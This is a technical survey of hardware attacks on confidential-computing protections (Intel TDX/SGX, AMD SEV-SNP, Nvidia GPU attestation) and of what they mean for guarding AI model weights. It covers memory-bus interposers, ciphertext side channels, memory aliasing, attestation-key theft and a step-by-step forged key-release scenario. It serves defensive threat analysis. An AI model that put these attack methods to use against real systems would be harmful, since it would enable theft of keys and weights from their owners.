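An experiment by Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), reported in *HyperTheft*, complicates the conclusion that weights are safe from a listener, although they agree that recovering the exact weights from repeated ciphertexts is infeasible. The software loads the weights before the model runs, so the repetitions come from intermediate results, which reflect the weights only partly and indirectly. The paper also cites earlier work in which one to five wrong values among roughly ten million were enough to ruin a network.

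So they tried to reproduce the model's function. For each address in the protected memory, they recorded whether each write repeated the previous ciphertext. They then trained a separate neural network to turn such a record into weights for a new, usually simpler model that does the same job as the original. The attacker didn't need to query the original model, know its structure or have any of its training data. For a task with two possible answers, the record of one run was enough.

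The substitute models reached 77 to 97 percent accuracy in the team's main summary of more than 8,000 generated sets of weights, while the victim models mostly scored between 90 and 98 percent. This is the strongest result on weights that anyone has obtained from ciphertext alone, and it would worry the owner of a small diagnostic model that runs on a CPU.

The models attacked were much simpler than a frontier model, though. They classified digits, photographs and chest X-rays or predicted stock prices, and none was a language model. For tasks with more than two answers, the method builds a separate substitute for each possible answer, and the largest test had ten. A language model chooses its next word from a vocabulary of many thousands. The team also collected its records without tapping a bus. It used a software tool on AMD's processors for only some layers of its largest model, and simulated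 another tool for the smaller models.

The biggest obstacle is that a frontier model runs on GPUs. Its intermediate results stay mostly in the high-bandwidth memory inside the GPU package, where a probe on the CPU's memory bus can't read them. Yuan and colleagues watched networks running on a CPU, where intermediate results pass through ordinary memory. The weights in high-bandwidth memory are unencrypted, as *CloakLM* (2026) also notes, but reading them takes a different attack.

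### Hiding the ciphertext from software

The first attackers to exploit repeated ciphertext on AMD's machines didn't need a probe, because the hypervisor on AMD's earlier processors could read a virtual machine's memory in encrypted form. Li, Zhang and colleagues used this in *CIPHERLEAKS* to break constant-time cryptography inside AMD's encrypted virtual machines. According to Wilke, SGX and TDX stop software from reading or writing the ciphertext, while SEV-SNP stops it only from writing.

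Intel's barrier depends on the ownership mark attached to each line of memory. The processor sets the mark to 1 when a CVM writes the line with its private key. If software outside the TEE later reads that line, the processor checks the mark and returns a fixed pattern regardless of the line's contents, so even repeated reads reveal nothing about them.

AMD's 2022 guidance left the problem to programmers, who could pad or scramble sensitive values so that each write looks different, using some extra memory. AMD later added Ciphertext Hiding to its Zen 5 processors. In *SNPeek*, a bulletin on a set of software attacks, AMD credits the feature with preventing attacks that rely on visible ciphertext. The bulletin lists the earlier EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series among the affected products.

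Both barriers limit who can request data from the processor, but an interposer reads ciphertext directly from the memory bus. When the CVM writes a line, the processor has to send the actual ciphertext over the bus so that the memory module can store it for the CVM to read back later. Someone attached to the bus therefore sees the ciphertext that the hypervisor is no longer allowed to see. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on a Zen 5 server by extracting signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran its constant-time code inside a CVM.

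### Membuster reads addresses

Researchers showed that the memory bus leaks information before they began attacking the encrypted data itself. The processor encrypts the data it stores but not the memory addresses, because an ordinary memory module needs the address to respond. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019), presented at a security conference in 2020, describes Membuster, an attack that reads only these addresses.

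The team attacked two programs running under the older SGX on a desktop Intel processor with DDR4 memory. One was the spell checker Hunspell, which looks up each word of a document in a table, so the sequence of addresses reveals the words. The other was Memcached, a fast lookup service set up to index emails. The data for a repeated word often stayed in the processor's cache, so looking it up again produced no traffic on the bus. The team therefore modified the operating system's SGX driver so that the program's data competed for a small part of the cache and was pushed out to memory more often.

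That change accounted for most of the improvement. Recovery rose from 34 to 82 percent for the email words and from 44 to 96 percent for a document of random words. *The Wizard of Oz* was harder because it is so repetitive. The team recovered at most 21 percent of its words until it added a second technique, which raised the figure to 85 percent. These methods slowed the spell checker by up to 36 percent, which the researchers thought a victim would struggle to tell from ordinary variation. They had limited access to the recording equipment, which belonged to the memory maker SK Hynix, and ran each configuration only once, checking the results against simulations.

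Address traces reveal little about weights because a neural network usually reads all its weights in the same order whatever the input. A trace would show the model's size and layout but not the values of its weights. Tapping wires is no longer the only way to get such traces. AMD's *TDXRay*, a bulletin on other researchers' work, describes a software tool that tracks a TDX virtual machine's memory accesses from the host, down to individual cache lines.

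### WireTap and TEE.fail read the data

The data wires are harder to read than the address wires, if only because they carry more traffic. Lee and colleagues estimated that logging all the data on a common type of DDR4 module would produce almost 18 gigabytes per second, four times the rate for addresses alone. That would have filled their analyser's 64 gigabytes of recording memory in under four seconds. The two attacks of 2025 could use much weaker equipment because they recorded only the traffic they needed.

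The first attack, WireTap, placed a passive interposer between an Intel server processor and its DDR4 memory, and the team slowed the traffic so that an old logic analyser could keep up. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives the reduced speed as 1,333 million transfers per second, below the slowest standard DDR4 rate of 1,600. The researchers built their dictionary from known values and used it to extract the attestation key from SGX. The only available figure for the attack's duration, about 45 minutes, comes from Briefly's condensed version of SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, so it deserves some caution.

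TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable TDX or SGX, which means 16 channels on DDR5. The team's equipment could watch only one, so the researchers worked out how the processor spreads addresses across its modules and modified the host's operating system kernel to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also forced that data out of the cache and controlled the protected program's pace to synchronize it with their recording.

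On a fifth-generation Xeon server that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, the TEE.fail attack extracted the key that Intel's software uses to certify attestation keys. With it, the researchers could sign reports for a machine that had no protection. On AMD's Zen 5, the poster reports keys taken from OpenSSL inside a CVM but not AMD's attestation key. This difference fits Sakurai's explanation of the Intel result, which is that SGX and TDX hold the attestation key in main memory, where it is exposed to the bus. Schneier quotes the news site Ars Technica as calling TEE.fail a "three-minute attack". The three minutes can't include working out the processor's memory layout beforehand, although that work needn't be repeated for each server of the same type.

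An attacker using TEE.fail gets plaintext only where a memory block has few possible values, and has to know the victim program well enough to find those blocks. Sakurai's statement that attacks such as TEE.fail and Battering RAM expose the memory of a TEE "in plaintext" is therefore too strong for TEE.fail.

The need to control the host's kernel is a serious limitation for someone who sneaks into a data center with an interposer, but not for a host operator, who already runs the server's operating system. The weight owner can't detect a modified kernel through attestation, because the CVM's report covers the software inside the CVM and the processor's firmware, and TEEs are designed on the assumption that the host's kernel is hostile. Control of the kernel would be a real obstacle only where the lab itself runs all the software on the machine, as in Nvidia's Confidential Bare Metal. The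 building's owner would then have to find another way to steer secrets onto the tapped channel.

### From $170,000 to under $1,000

For several years, the standard figure for the cost of such an attack was $170,000. This was the purchase price, given in the Membuster paper, of a commercial analyser that could record DDR4 traffic at full speed. Lee and colleagues also listed two cheaper options that rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so an attack completed within a month already cost less than $10,000 in 2019.

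Chuang and colleagues call the higher figure a vast overestimate. They built their DDR5 setup for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, including outdated analysers that the manufacturers never intended for this purpose, and they argue that hobbyists could do the same. The expensive analyser could log every memory request on a common DDR4 module for about 14 seconds, but it recorded only addresses. The cheap setup reads the data itself and was enough to steal a key, but the attacker has to know in advance what to look for and needs the host's kernel to put that data in the right place.

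The drop in price matters most where operators are anonymous and numerous. Chuang and colleagues had in mind blockchain networks that let anyone join with a server that passes attestation. Some of those networks had dismissed physical attacks as laboratory exercises that need expensive equipment. For a company that owns racks of AI servers, $170,000 was never much of a barrier. Such a company needed a demonstration that the method works on current processors and memory, and it has had one since October 2025.

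The work published in 2026 doesn't point to a quick fix. Intel told the TEE.fail team that it can't change the memory encryption engine with a microcode update, the usual way to patch a processor already in service. The team expects bus attacks to remain viable for the foreseeable future. Sakurai, writing in September 2026, reaches the same view from the history of SGX and considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Partly for performance reasons, Intel has discontinued the PC version of SGX, whose tweak changed on every write.

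## Altering and replaying encrypted memory

Encryption alone does little to stop an attacker who can write to memory as well as read it. AES can decrypt any 16 bytes into some other 16 bytes, so if the attacker overwrites a block of ciphertext, the processor decrypts the new block without an error and passes the result to the program. Without the key, the attacker can't choose that result, which is effectively random. But they can put back ciphertext that the processor produced earlier, which decrypts to meaningful data.

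A CVM therefore needs three guarantees about its memory. The data must be unmodified, meaning that the processor wrote those bytes for this CVM. It must be in the right place, so that a valid block from one address can't replace a block at another. And it must be up to date. If a program changes a setting from "locked" to "unlocked" and later back to "locked", an attacker who then restores the "unlocked" version has put genuine but outdated data at the correct address.

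Tampering with the weights themselves gains a thief nothing, because an altered weight is still secret. Replaying an old copy doesn't help either, since weights don't change after loading. The danger is that tampering can make the software around the weights leak them. Wilke's *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (2025) describes an attack called SEVered on AMD's earlier encrypted virtual machines. The hypervisor waited for a service inside the virtual machine to send out some data, then changed which page of physical memory the service's address pointed to. The service sent out the contents of the substituted page, already decrypted. A model server sends data out all day, so an attacker could use it in the same way.

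### AMD's table of page owners

SEVered worked because a virtual machine's memory addresses go through two translations. The virtual machine's own tables turn a program's address into a "guest" address, which the virtual machine treats as physical. The hypervisor's tables then turn the guest address into a real location on the memory modules. The hypervisor has to control this second step because it divides the server's memory among its virtual machines.

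SEV-SNP checks the outcome against the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which holds a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page, at which guest address it belongs, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer*, trace what happens when a hypervisor tries to swap a page:

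1. The CVM stores a secret at guest address A, which the hypervisor has backed with page X. The table lists X as belonging to this CVM at address A, and as accepted.
2. The hypervisor assigns page Y to the same CVM and the same address, then points its own translation tables at Y. The instruction that assigns a page always clears the "accepted" mark.
3. The CVM reads address A. The processor finds that Y lacks the mark and raises an exception inside the CVM.
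4. The CVM has already accepted a page at address A once, so the exception means that the hypervisor has changed the page. The CVM should shut down.

The last step depends on the software in the CVM. If that software accepted page Y instead, the hypervisor could then switch between X and Y at any time.

The processor also checks the table when the hypervisor tries to write to a page, and blocks the write if a CVM owns the page. This stops the hypervisor from corrupting a CVM's memory or restoring old ciphertext. The table takes up only 0.4 percent of memory, or 4 gigabytes per terabyte.

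However, the RMP controls only who may write to an address through the processor. It holds no information about the data stored there, and AMD's encryption has no checksum that would reveal a changed block. If someone changes the data while bypassing the ownership check, the CVM reads the new contents without an exception. The primer's argument that SEV-SNP detects replay holds only if each physical address maps to its own memory location.

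### Intel's ownership bit and 28-bit tag

Intel's logical integrity mode relies on the one-bit ownership mark that TDX attaches to each 64-byte line. AMD's processors block a hostile write, but Intel's allow it and detect it afterwards. According to Intel, the processor doesn't check the mark when the host overwrites a whole line, but the write resets the mark to 0. When the CVM next reads the line, the processor returns a fixed pattern and flags the line as "poisoned", meaning known to be bad. The host can destroy a CVM's data this way but can't substitute its own.

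A single bit can't show which CVM wrote a line. If a line from one CVM appeared in another's memory, its bit would still be 1 and the check would pass, although the contents would decrypt to noise because the two CVMs use different keys. The bit is also stored in the memory module with the data, so anyone who can alter the data can also alter the bit.

Cryptographic integrity mode adds the 28-bit tag, although Intel's paper gives the length as 29 bits in some places. In simplified form:

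tag = MAC(C, T, b)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a function that only someone with its secret key can compute. C is the line's ciphertext, T is the tweak derived from its address, and b stands for the ownership mark and the poison flag. If an attacker changes the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches. If the attacker moves the line to another address, T changes and the check also fails. Each CVM's tweaks also depend on its own key, so a line from a different CVM fails the check even at the same address.

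An attacker who makes up a line has to guess its tag. A guess succeeds about once in 268 million tries if the tag has 28 bits, or once in 537 million if it has 29. With 28 bits, the attacker needs about 186 million tries for an even chance of at least one success. After a failed check the processor poisons the line, which according to Wilke is meant to stop repeated guessing. If every failure forced a one-minute restart of the CVM, one server would need about 354 years to reach an even chance, and a thousand servers would need about four months. Even a successful forgery would decrypt to random bytes.

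An attacker can replay old memory without guessing, because nothing in the tag formula depends on time. If the attacker copies a line and its tag, then restores both after the program has changed the line, the processor computes the old tag again and finds that it matches.

### BadRAM creates a second address for the same memory

Researchers from Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham found a cheap way around AMD's ownership checks in 2024. SecurityWeek's *BadRAM Attack Uses $10 Equipment to Break AMD Processor Protections* describes the method, which uses a memory module that misreports its size. A small chip on every module stores the module's size and other properties. The BIOS reads this chip when the server starts and uses the data to configure the processor's memory controller.

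The team changed the record so that the module appeared twice as large as it was. The processor then used one more address bit than the module had, and the module ignored the extra bit. Any two addresses that differed only in that bit led to the same memory cells. The attacker needed administrator rights on the server and had to handle the module once, after which the attack ran entirely in software.

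This kind of aliasing defeats the RMP because the table has a separate entry for each of the two addresses, one assigning its page to the CVM and the other assigning its page to the host. The processor therefore lets the hypervisor write to the host's page, and the data lands in the CVM's memory. The RMP itself is stored in ordinary memory, and the team found that it was unencrypted, so the hypervisor could edit it directly through an alias.

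In two small demonstrations on a server with an AMD EPYC 7313P processor and DDR4 memory, the team swapped two of a CVM's pages unnoticed and scrambled a buffer inside a CVM. In a complete attack, the team replayed an old encrypted fingerprint so that a CVM with a backdoor passed attestation. The owner would then have sent that CVM the key to an encrypted disk. Wilke concludes that BadRAM in effect downgrades SEV-SNP to its predecessor, which had no defence against memory tampering.

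The same trick failed on Intel's servers. On a Xeon with the server version of SGX, the team could create aliases, but reading protected memory through them returned only zeros. When the team enlarged the protected area to include both aliased addresses, the machine did not start. A newer Xeon with DDR5 memory started, but neither TDX nor SGX would run. The researchers took this as evidence that Intel checks all memory for aliases.

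Attackers may not always need to touch the module. Of the 24 modules in the thesis's main comparison, at least two consumer models left the configuration chip open to changes from software, whereas all the server modules came with write protection. *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (University of Birmingham, 2026) describes a later attack that uses such unprotected chips to break Windows 11 security features. On servers, somebody still has to remove the write protection by hand, which the machine's owner can do at any time.

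### Why a check at startup is not enough

Intel's engineers had planned for aliasing before BadRAM. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two cases. In "outside-in" aliasing, an unprotected address leads into protected memory, and the ownership mark catches it. In "inside-in" aliasing, both addresses are in protected memory, so a line written through either one carries the right mark. The engineers wrote that they could not add hardware to detect this while the server runs, so trusted firmware looks for such aliases during startup, before it enables SGX. Since the fourth generation of Xeon server processors, a dedicated module has done this check without relying on the BIOS.

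Testing every address in a large server would take too long, so the BadRAM paper suggests testing each address bit separately. The firmware writes a random value to one address and reads another address that differs only in the bit under test. If the same value comes back, the module is ignoring that bit. The researchers could find no published description of how Intel's own scan works.

AMD added a startup check after BadRAM. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead write that the attestation report shows whether a server has completed the check. A weight owner can therefore refuse to send the model key to a server that has not.

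But a startup check can't detect tampering that begins afterwards. The BadRAM team warned that an attacker with modified hardware "could easily hide any manipulations from a boot time alias check". A device could pass addresses through unchanged during the firmware's check and start redirecting them later.

Battering RAM, published in 2025, did this with a cheap interposer for DDR4 memory that is transparent during startup and creates aliases on command while the server runs. KU Leuven concluded that the hardware design remains exposed despite the software fixes that followed BadRAM. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness, and they released the information needed to build the interposer.

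The attack does more damage to the server version of SGX than to SEV-SNP because SGX encrypts all its protected programs, called enclaves, with a single key. The same data at the same address therefore produces the same ciphertext in any enclave, including one the attacker wrote. Attackers can read and write the victim's data unencrypted by redirecting memory traffic between their own enclave and the victim's. SEV-SNP gives every CVM its own key, which prevents this. But the interposer still brings back the attacks that BadRAM made possible, including replay.

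The Battering RAM paper considers Intel's cryptographic mode more robust. The paper's device is cheap because it only changes addresses and leaves the reading and writing to software on the host. That software can restore the 64 bytes of old ciphertext but not the old tag, because the processor itself fills in the spare bits where Intel keeps the tag. The check therefore fails. Restoring both would take an interposer that can capture and replay the full data traffic, which the paper considers possible in theory but much harder to build. Intel also pointed customers to its newer memory encryption as additional protection, according to SecurityWeek.

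*SecDDR* (2022), which proposes a design for secure memory modules, describes an attack that weakens this argument. The attacker interferes with the address signals so that the processor's own write goes to the wrong place. The old data and its tag stay where they were and still match, so the processor accepts them on the next read. The attacker has to control the address signals at exactly the right moment, but doesn't need to control the data traffic.

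In principle, a device that redirects addresses could produce a replay that Intel's tag doesn't detect. It is uncertain whether a cheap device could do this on a TDX server, because the Battering RAM experiments on Intel machines targeted SGX. *SecDDR* proposes adding an encrypted check to every write, covering the write's destination, so that the memory module can reject a misdirected write before carrying it out, but existing modules can't do this.

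### Counters, trees and the cost of freshness

To detect a replay, the processor needs some record of how recent each line is. The usual method is to keep a counter n for every line, raise it by one at each write, and include it in the tag:

tag = MAC(C, T, n)

If the line's counter is now 8, a copy saved when it was 7 fails the check. But the counters take up too much space to keep inside the processor, and if they are in ordinary memory, the attacker can replay the old counter together with the old line and tag.

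An integrity tree solves this by protecting the counters the same way as the data. A second layer of counters covers groups of counters in the first, a third layer covers the second, and so on until the top layer is small enough to keep on the chip. To check a line, the processor checks each layer above it in turn. An attacker who restores an old line, tag and counter also has to restore every layer above them, and can't reach the top one because it is on the chip.

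The original SGX, built for PCs, worked this way. It used a 56-bit counter and a 56-bit tag, and a failed check locked the processor. BadRAM reports that aliasing worked on an Intel mini PC with this version, because the original SGX had no check for it. But the processor would have detected any altered or replayed data. The attack could reveal only which 64-byte lines the program wrote to, since the ciphertext changed at every write.

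According to Wilke, this protection slowed memory-intensive programs by up to 14 percent, and the tree and tags took up about a quarter as much memory as the data they protected. The original SGX could protect at most 256 megabytes according to Wilke, and 512 megabytes according to the TEE.fail researchers.

Johnson and colleagues explain why Intel didn't enlarge the tree for servers. Each extra layer lets the tree protect eight times as much memory. Going from 256 megabytes to a terabyte is a factor of 4,096, or 8<sup>4</sup>, so the tree would need four more layers, and a read that found none of those layers in the processor's cache would need four more trips to memory. Keeping the same number of layers would take 4,096 times as much storage on the chip. At the old ratio, the tree and tags for a terabyte of protected data would fill about 250 gigabytes.

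Intel dropped the integrity tree from the server version of SGX, so the only delay added to each memory access is a small one for encryption. Its engineers called this a trade-off between performance and security, and their 2021 comparison shows that the new version has no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks. The Battering RAM attack exploited that gap in 2025.

The table compares the defences against someone who can change the contents of the memory modules directly, without going through the processor's access checks.

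| Defence | Altered data | Data moved from another address | Old data put back | Storage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's Reverse Map Table | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected | 0.4 percent of memory |
| Intel's ownership bit | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected | One spare error-correction bit per line |
| Intel's 28-bit tag | Detected, except for one blind guess in 268 million | Detected | Undetected | 28 spare error-correction bits per line |
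| Tags, counters and tree in the original SGX | Detected | Detected | Detected | About 25 percent on top of the data |

Researchers have since proposed trees with lower overhead, for instance with smaller counters that let each layer cover more memory. Wilke writes that industry has not adopted any of them. A weight owner might need a tree for only part of a CVM's memory, because the weights make up most of the data and never change after loading, and Intel's tag already protects unchanging data fairly well. The smaller amount of data that programs keep rewriting, such as keys, page tables and operating system state, does need freshness, but neither TDX nor SEV-SNP offers a tree for even this part.

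### DDR5 and memory outside the server's own slots

Current servers use DDR5, and none of the published attacks has been shown to alter or replay encrypted memory on it. Battering RAM changes what the processor reads, but its interposer works only with DDR4. TEE.fail's interposer works with DDR5 but only records. BadRAM's false size record also works on DDR5 modules, but Intel's startup check stopped it when the team tested them with TDX. The team ran its attacks on AMD only with DDR4.

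The main protection that AMD's current servers have against this kind of attack is the difficulty of building a DDR5 interposer that redirects addresses, since it would have to handle faster signals. Their memory encryption has no tag, and a device that waits until after startup to redirect addresses would pass AMD's alias check, as Battering RAM's did. Intel's servers are also protected by the tag if the host has switched on cryptographic mode.

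Some servers can also use memory on an expansion card or in a separate box, attached through a standard called Compute Express Link (CXL). The device's own controller decides where each address ends up, so an alias could arise inside the device instead of on a memory bus. *Analyzing the Security Implications of the CXL.mem Protocol*, Boje's bachelor's thesis from Lübeck, describes an experiment that induced aliasing by masking address bits. Boje distinguishes this test setup from a real attack and discusses aliases that change while the machine runs as a possible future class of attack.

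Intel warns that not all its processors support memory protection for every type of memory. The tag also has to be stored in spare error-correction bits. A weight owner whose CVM uses CXL memory therefore can't assume that cryptographic mode covers that memory, even when the mode is on.

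## Forging the proof that a server is genuine

An attacker who reads or alters a CVM's memory compromises only that CVM, and needs equipment attached to its server while it runs. A stolen attestation key can be used anywhere. Chuang and colleagues state that they can sign false reports "on any CPU" with the Intel key they extracted in TEE.fail. A host operator could open one machine, take its key, and then pass off other computers as protected without attaching a probe to them.

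With a forged report, an attacker can get the decryption key for the weights from the weight owner's own service. This also avoids the main obstacle to stealing weights from the memory bus, which is that they are too unpredictable to identify with a dictionary of ciphertexts.

### Who signs the reports

On an Intel server, two small Intel-signed programs share the work. Both are SGX enclaves, so their data passes through the server's main memory in encrypted form. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Proof of Cloud*:

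1. The Quoting Enclave creates the attestation key, with which it will sign reports for CVMs.
2. The Provisioning Certification Enclave confirms that it is dealing with a genuine enclave on the same machine.
3. It derives a key of its own, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), from secrets in the processor, and uses it to sign a certificate for the attestation key.
4. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK, which connects the chain to Intel.

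Each signed TDX report carries both certificates, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of how CVMs fall short in public clouds. A verifier can therefore follow the chain from the report up to Intel. The PCK depends on the individual processor and on the security level of its firmware, so a security update gives the server a new PCK.

SGX and TDX both rely on the Provisioning Certification Enclave, so anyone who has a server's PCK can create a new attestation key, certify it, and sign reports for either technology.

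On AMD servers, a separate small processor on the CPU chip, the AMD Secure Processor, signs the reports. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain that it runs its own firmware and uses a signing key derived from fuses that AMD sets during manufacture. AMD's key distribution service supplies the certificates. Chuang and colleagues took other keys from an AMD server but do not report taking the signing key. On the first generation of SEV-SNP processors, however, researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the secret from which the key is derived, which allowed them to forge reports for those chips.

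Nvidia also keeps its signing keys on the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the process in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), partly by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100. The GPU mixes a secret from its fuses with fingerprints of its firmware to produce the attestation key, and its permanent identity key signs a certificate for it. The full chain has five certificates, two from the GPU and three from Nvidia's driver. Because the driver could be compromised, the verifier uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate. It also checks with Nvidia whether any certificate has been revoked. Neither WireTap nor TEE.fail extracted an Nvidia key, and the TEE.fail team found that its attack didn't need one.

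### What the researchers did with Intel's keys

WireTap used an interposer to recover the attestation key of SGX's Quoting Enclave. The Hacker News (2025) noted that an attacker could install such a device on site or through the supply chain, so a key could be stolen before the server reaches its data center.

The team used forged reports against four blockchain networks that rely on SGX. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes the attack on one of them, Secret Network. The researchers joined its test network with a forged report and received the "consensus seed", a secret that the network's nodes share. Secret Network confirmed in a statement that the attack lets any code pose as a legitimate enclave.

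Of the published experiments, this one comes closest to the theft of a model key. On a test network, a remote system judged a report valid and sent a secret, though not a model key, to a machine that should never have had it.

After WireTap, Phala, one of the four networks, announced that it was replacing SGX with TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing. TEE.fail then broke the guarantees of both replacements on Phala's software.

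TEE.fail extracted the PCK, which is one level up the chain. It used the PCK to certify attestation keys that no Quoting Enclave had created, then used those keys to sign reports for software running without any TEE. According to the Ritual employee's post, one forged TDX report contained nonsensical fingerprints and still passed Intel's standard verification at the highest trust level, "UpToDate". A weight owner who compares fingerprints with approved values would have rejected that report, but a forger can just as easily enter the approved values.

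The top rating, "UpToDate", reflects Intel's firmware and its known security fixes. Intel treats interposers as out of scope, so it did not give TEE.fail an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A server vulnerable to the attack therefore keeps its top rating.

Chuang and colleagues also examined BuilderNet, a live service that uses TDX to assemble blocks for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. According to the forum post, they used a non-production instance.

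The experiment most relevant to AI involved dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in TDX. The researchers presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. They then ran two applications without TEE protection, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, and Nvidia's attestation still passed.

Neither team reported taking the weights of a frontier model or attacking a service that releases a model's key. The dstack experiment undermined the assurance that a workload was running in a protected GPU. To steal weights using that result, an attacker would need a target whose owner ships an encrypted model and trusts the reports, as Nvidia's server design recommends.

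### A real GPU report from the wrong computer

The borrowed Nvidia report was genuine. A real Nvidia GPU had signed it, and its certificates led back to Nvidia.

The trick works because the report the GPU signs doesn't identify the CVM that asked for it. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the report contains the verifier's random number, fingerprints of the GPU's firmware and settings, and the versions of its software. An attacker can pass the random number to a computer with a properly configured GPU, perhaps a rented one, and get back a fresh report containing that number.

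On an honest server, the CVM's software links the GPU's report to the CPU's. The Nvidia driver inside the CVM sets up an encrypted session with the GPU, so the CVM can identify the GPU it is using and confirm its identity to outsiders. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does this by placing the GPU's report in the user data field of the TDX report. That field holds only 64 bytes, so a CVM would normally store a hash of the longer report there.

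The CPU signs a hash of the GPU report, so if someone swaps the report on its way to the verifier, it will no longer match the hash. This protection fails if an attacker can forge the CPU's signature, because the attacker can then sign the hash of any GPU report. The GPU does not attest to the confidential virtual machine.

Verification services have begun to combine the two reports, with varying rigour. Intel's attestation service accepts both in one request but collects "independent evidence" for each, and its documentation allows the GPU to be on a remote server. The security company Fortanix issues a certificate that it says binds both TEEs into a single identity. The procedure it describes only verifies each report and then validates both signatures, so a forged Intel report paired with a borrowed GPU report would pass.

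*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by employees of Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, is the most explicit attempt at a binding. It covers TDX machines with Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud and defines a joint result for the CPU, the CVM and the GPUs. One field records whether these parts are "provably bound to each other", and the weight owner is expected to release secrets only if they are.

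The draft is a step forward, since a verifier at least has to answer the question. But the field is optional and can read "unknown". The draft standardises how to report a binding, not how to create one, and it doesn't cover AMD's processors. It also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data with each other over NVLink, which rules out a model spread over several GPUs in the usual way. The May version was due to expire on 22 November 2026, because such drafts are valid for six months at most.

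A stronger link to the GPU on the CPU's side, such as one enforced by the processor instead of the driver, would make it harder to deceive an honest CVM about its GPU. It would protect the weight owner less if the evidence still arrived in a report signed with the stolen key. To withstand forgery, the GPU itself would have to sign something that identifies its partner, and the verifier would need a way to check that partner without relying on Intel's chain.

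### One key release, check by check

Suppose an AI lab has sent an encrypted model to a server operator in another country. The servers use TDX and Nvidia GPUs, and the lab relies on the key-release procedure in Nvidia's server design.

The operator has extracted the PCK from one of its servers. It writes a program that imitates the approved CVM, runs it on an ordinary machine, and requests the model key from the lab's service. It also has a genuine Nvidia GPU in confidential mode on another computer. The table shows the result of each of the lab's checks.

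| The lab's check | Outcome | What the check still establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both reports contain the lab's new random number | Passes | The reports are recent |
| The CPU report's signature is valid and its certificates lead to Intel | Passes | The signer has a key from a genuine Intel processor |
| Intel has not revoked the certificate and rates the firmware as up to date | Passes until someone reports the theft or Intel requires newer firmware | The status of the server that the key came from |
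| The CVM's fingerprints match the approved image | Passes, because the operator copies the approved values | Nothing |
| Debug mode, which would open the CVM's memory to the host, is off | Passes, because the operator writes "off" | Nothing |
| The GPU report's signature, certificates and firmware fingerprints are valid | Passes, because the report is real | A suitable GPU exists somewhere |
| The CPU report contains a hash of the GPU report | Passes, because the operator inserts it | Nothing |
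| The lab encrypts the model key for the public key named in the CPU report | Works, but the operator has the matching private key | Outsiders can't intercept the model key |

An operator can easily copy the approved fingerprints. It already has the approved image, which it is supposed to run, so it can start the image once in a real CVM and read the fingerprints from the resulting report. The configuration template attached to Nvidia's server design requires the image's fingerprint to be on file before a production key release. This check catches an operator who alters the image and submits a genuine report, but not one who forges a report containing the approved fingerprints.

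Only the revocation check could still expose the operator, and it requires someone to know about the theft. A passive interposer leaves no trace in the server's reports. If Intel raises the required firmware level, the stolen key loses its top rating, but the operator can update its server and extract the new key in the same way. According to the forum post, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes.

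The operator needs only one successful request to get the key. It already stores the encrypted weights, so it can then decrypt the whole file on a computer without confidential computing. The release looks normal in the lab's log, and the lab can't take the key back.

A lab could insist on AMD servers. The setup Nvidia validated with Fortanix for its design uses them, according to Nvidia's *Reference Implementations*, and TEE.fail did not forge an AMD report. Requiring AMD would close the simplest route but leave two others, neither of which anyone has demonstrated on a model key.

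In the first, the AMD Secure Processor signs a false statement. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead write that the processor keeps a page of data on each CVM, including the fingerprint of the CVM's software, and protects the page with encryption and the table of page owners. An attacker who can alias memory can bypass the table, as the BadRAM team did when it replayed an old fingerprint.

In the second, the key leaks even though every check in the table holds. The operator runs the approved CVM on a genuine AMD server, and the lab encrypts the model key so that only a private key inside that CVM can decrypt it. The operator then reads that private key from the memory bus while the CVM uses it. Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a CVM on an AMD server in a similar way. Whether this attack would work here depends on which cryptographic code the CVM uses and how often the operator can make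 it run.

### What an honest report leaves out

Even a truthful TDX report describes only the chip, its firmware, and the CVM's software and settings. It includes an identifier unique to the processor, but nothing that connects the identifier to an owner or location. Rezabek and colleagues call this gap "location-oblivious". An operator can move a certified workload from a guarded data center to a private workshop, and the verifier has no cryptographic way to detect the change. The report also has no field for an interposer, because the processor can't detect a device that only observes memory traffic.

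The forum post points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so the author could run the same firmware on a TDX server in a basement and get a report that looked exactly like one from a Google data center. The report would not be forged, because the hardware is real and the software is approved, but the person in the basement could attach anything to the memory bus.

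A report also describes only the moment when the hardware produced it. Kostal and colleagues assume that the hardware stays the same after the CVM starts, and warn that adding a GPU later would invalidate the result. Even repeating attestation wouldn't reveal a probe on the memory bus, because the second report would look the same as the first.

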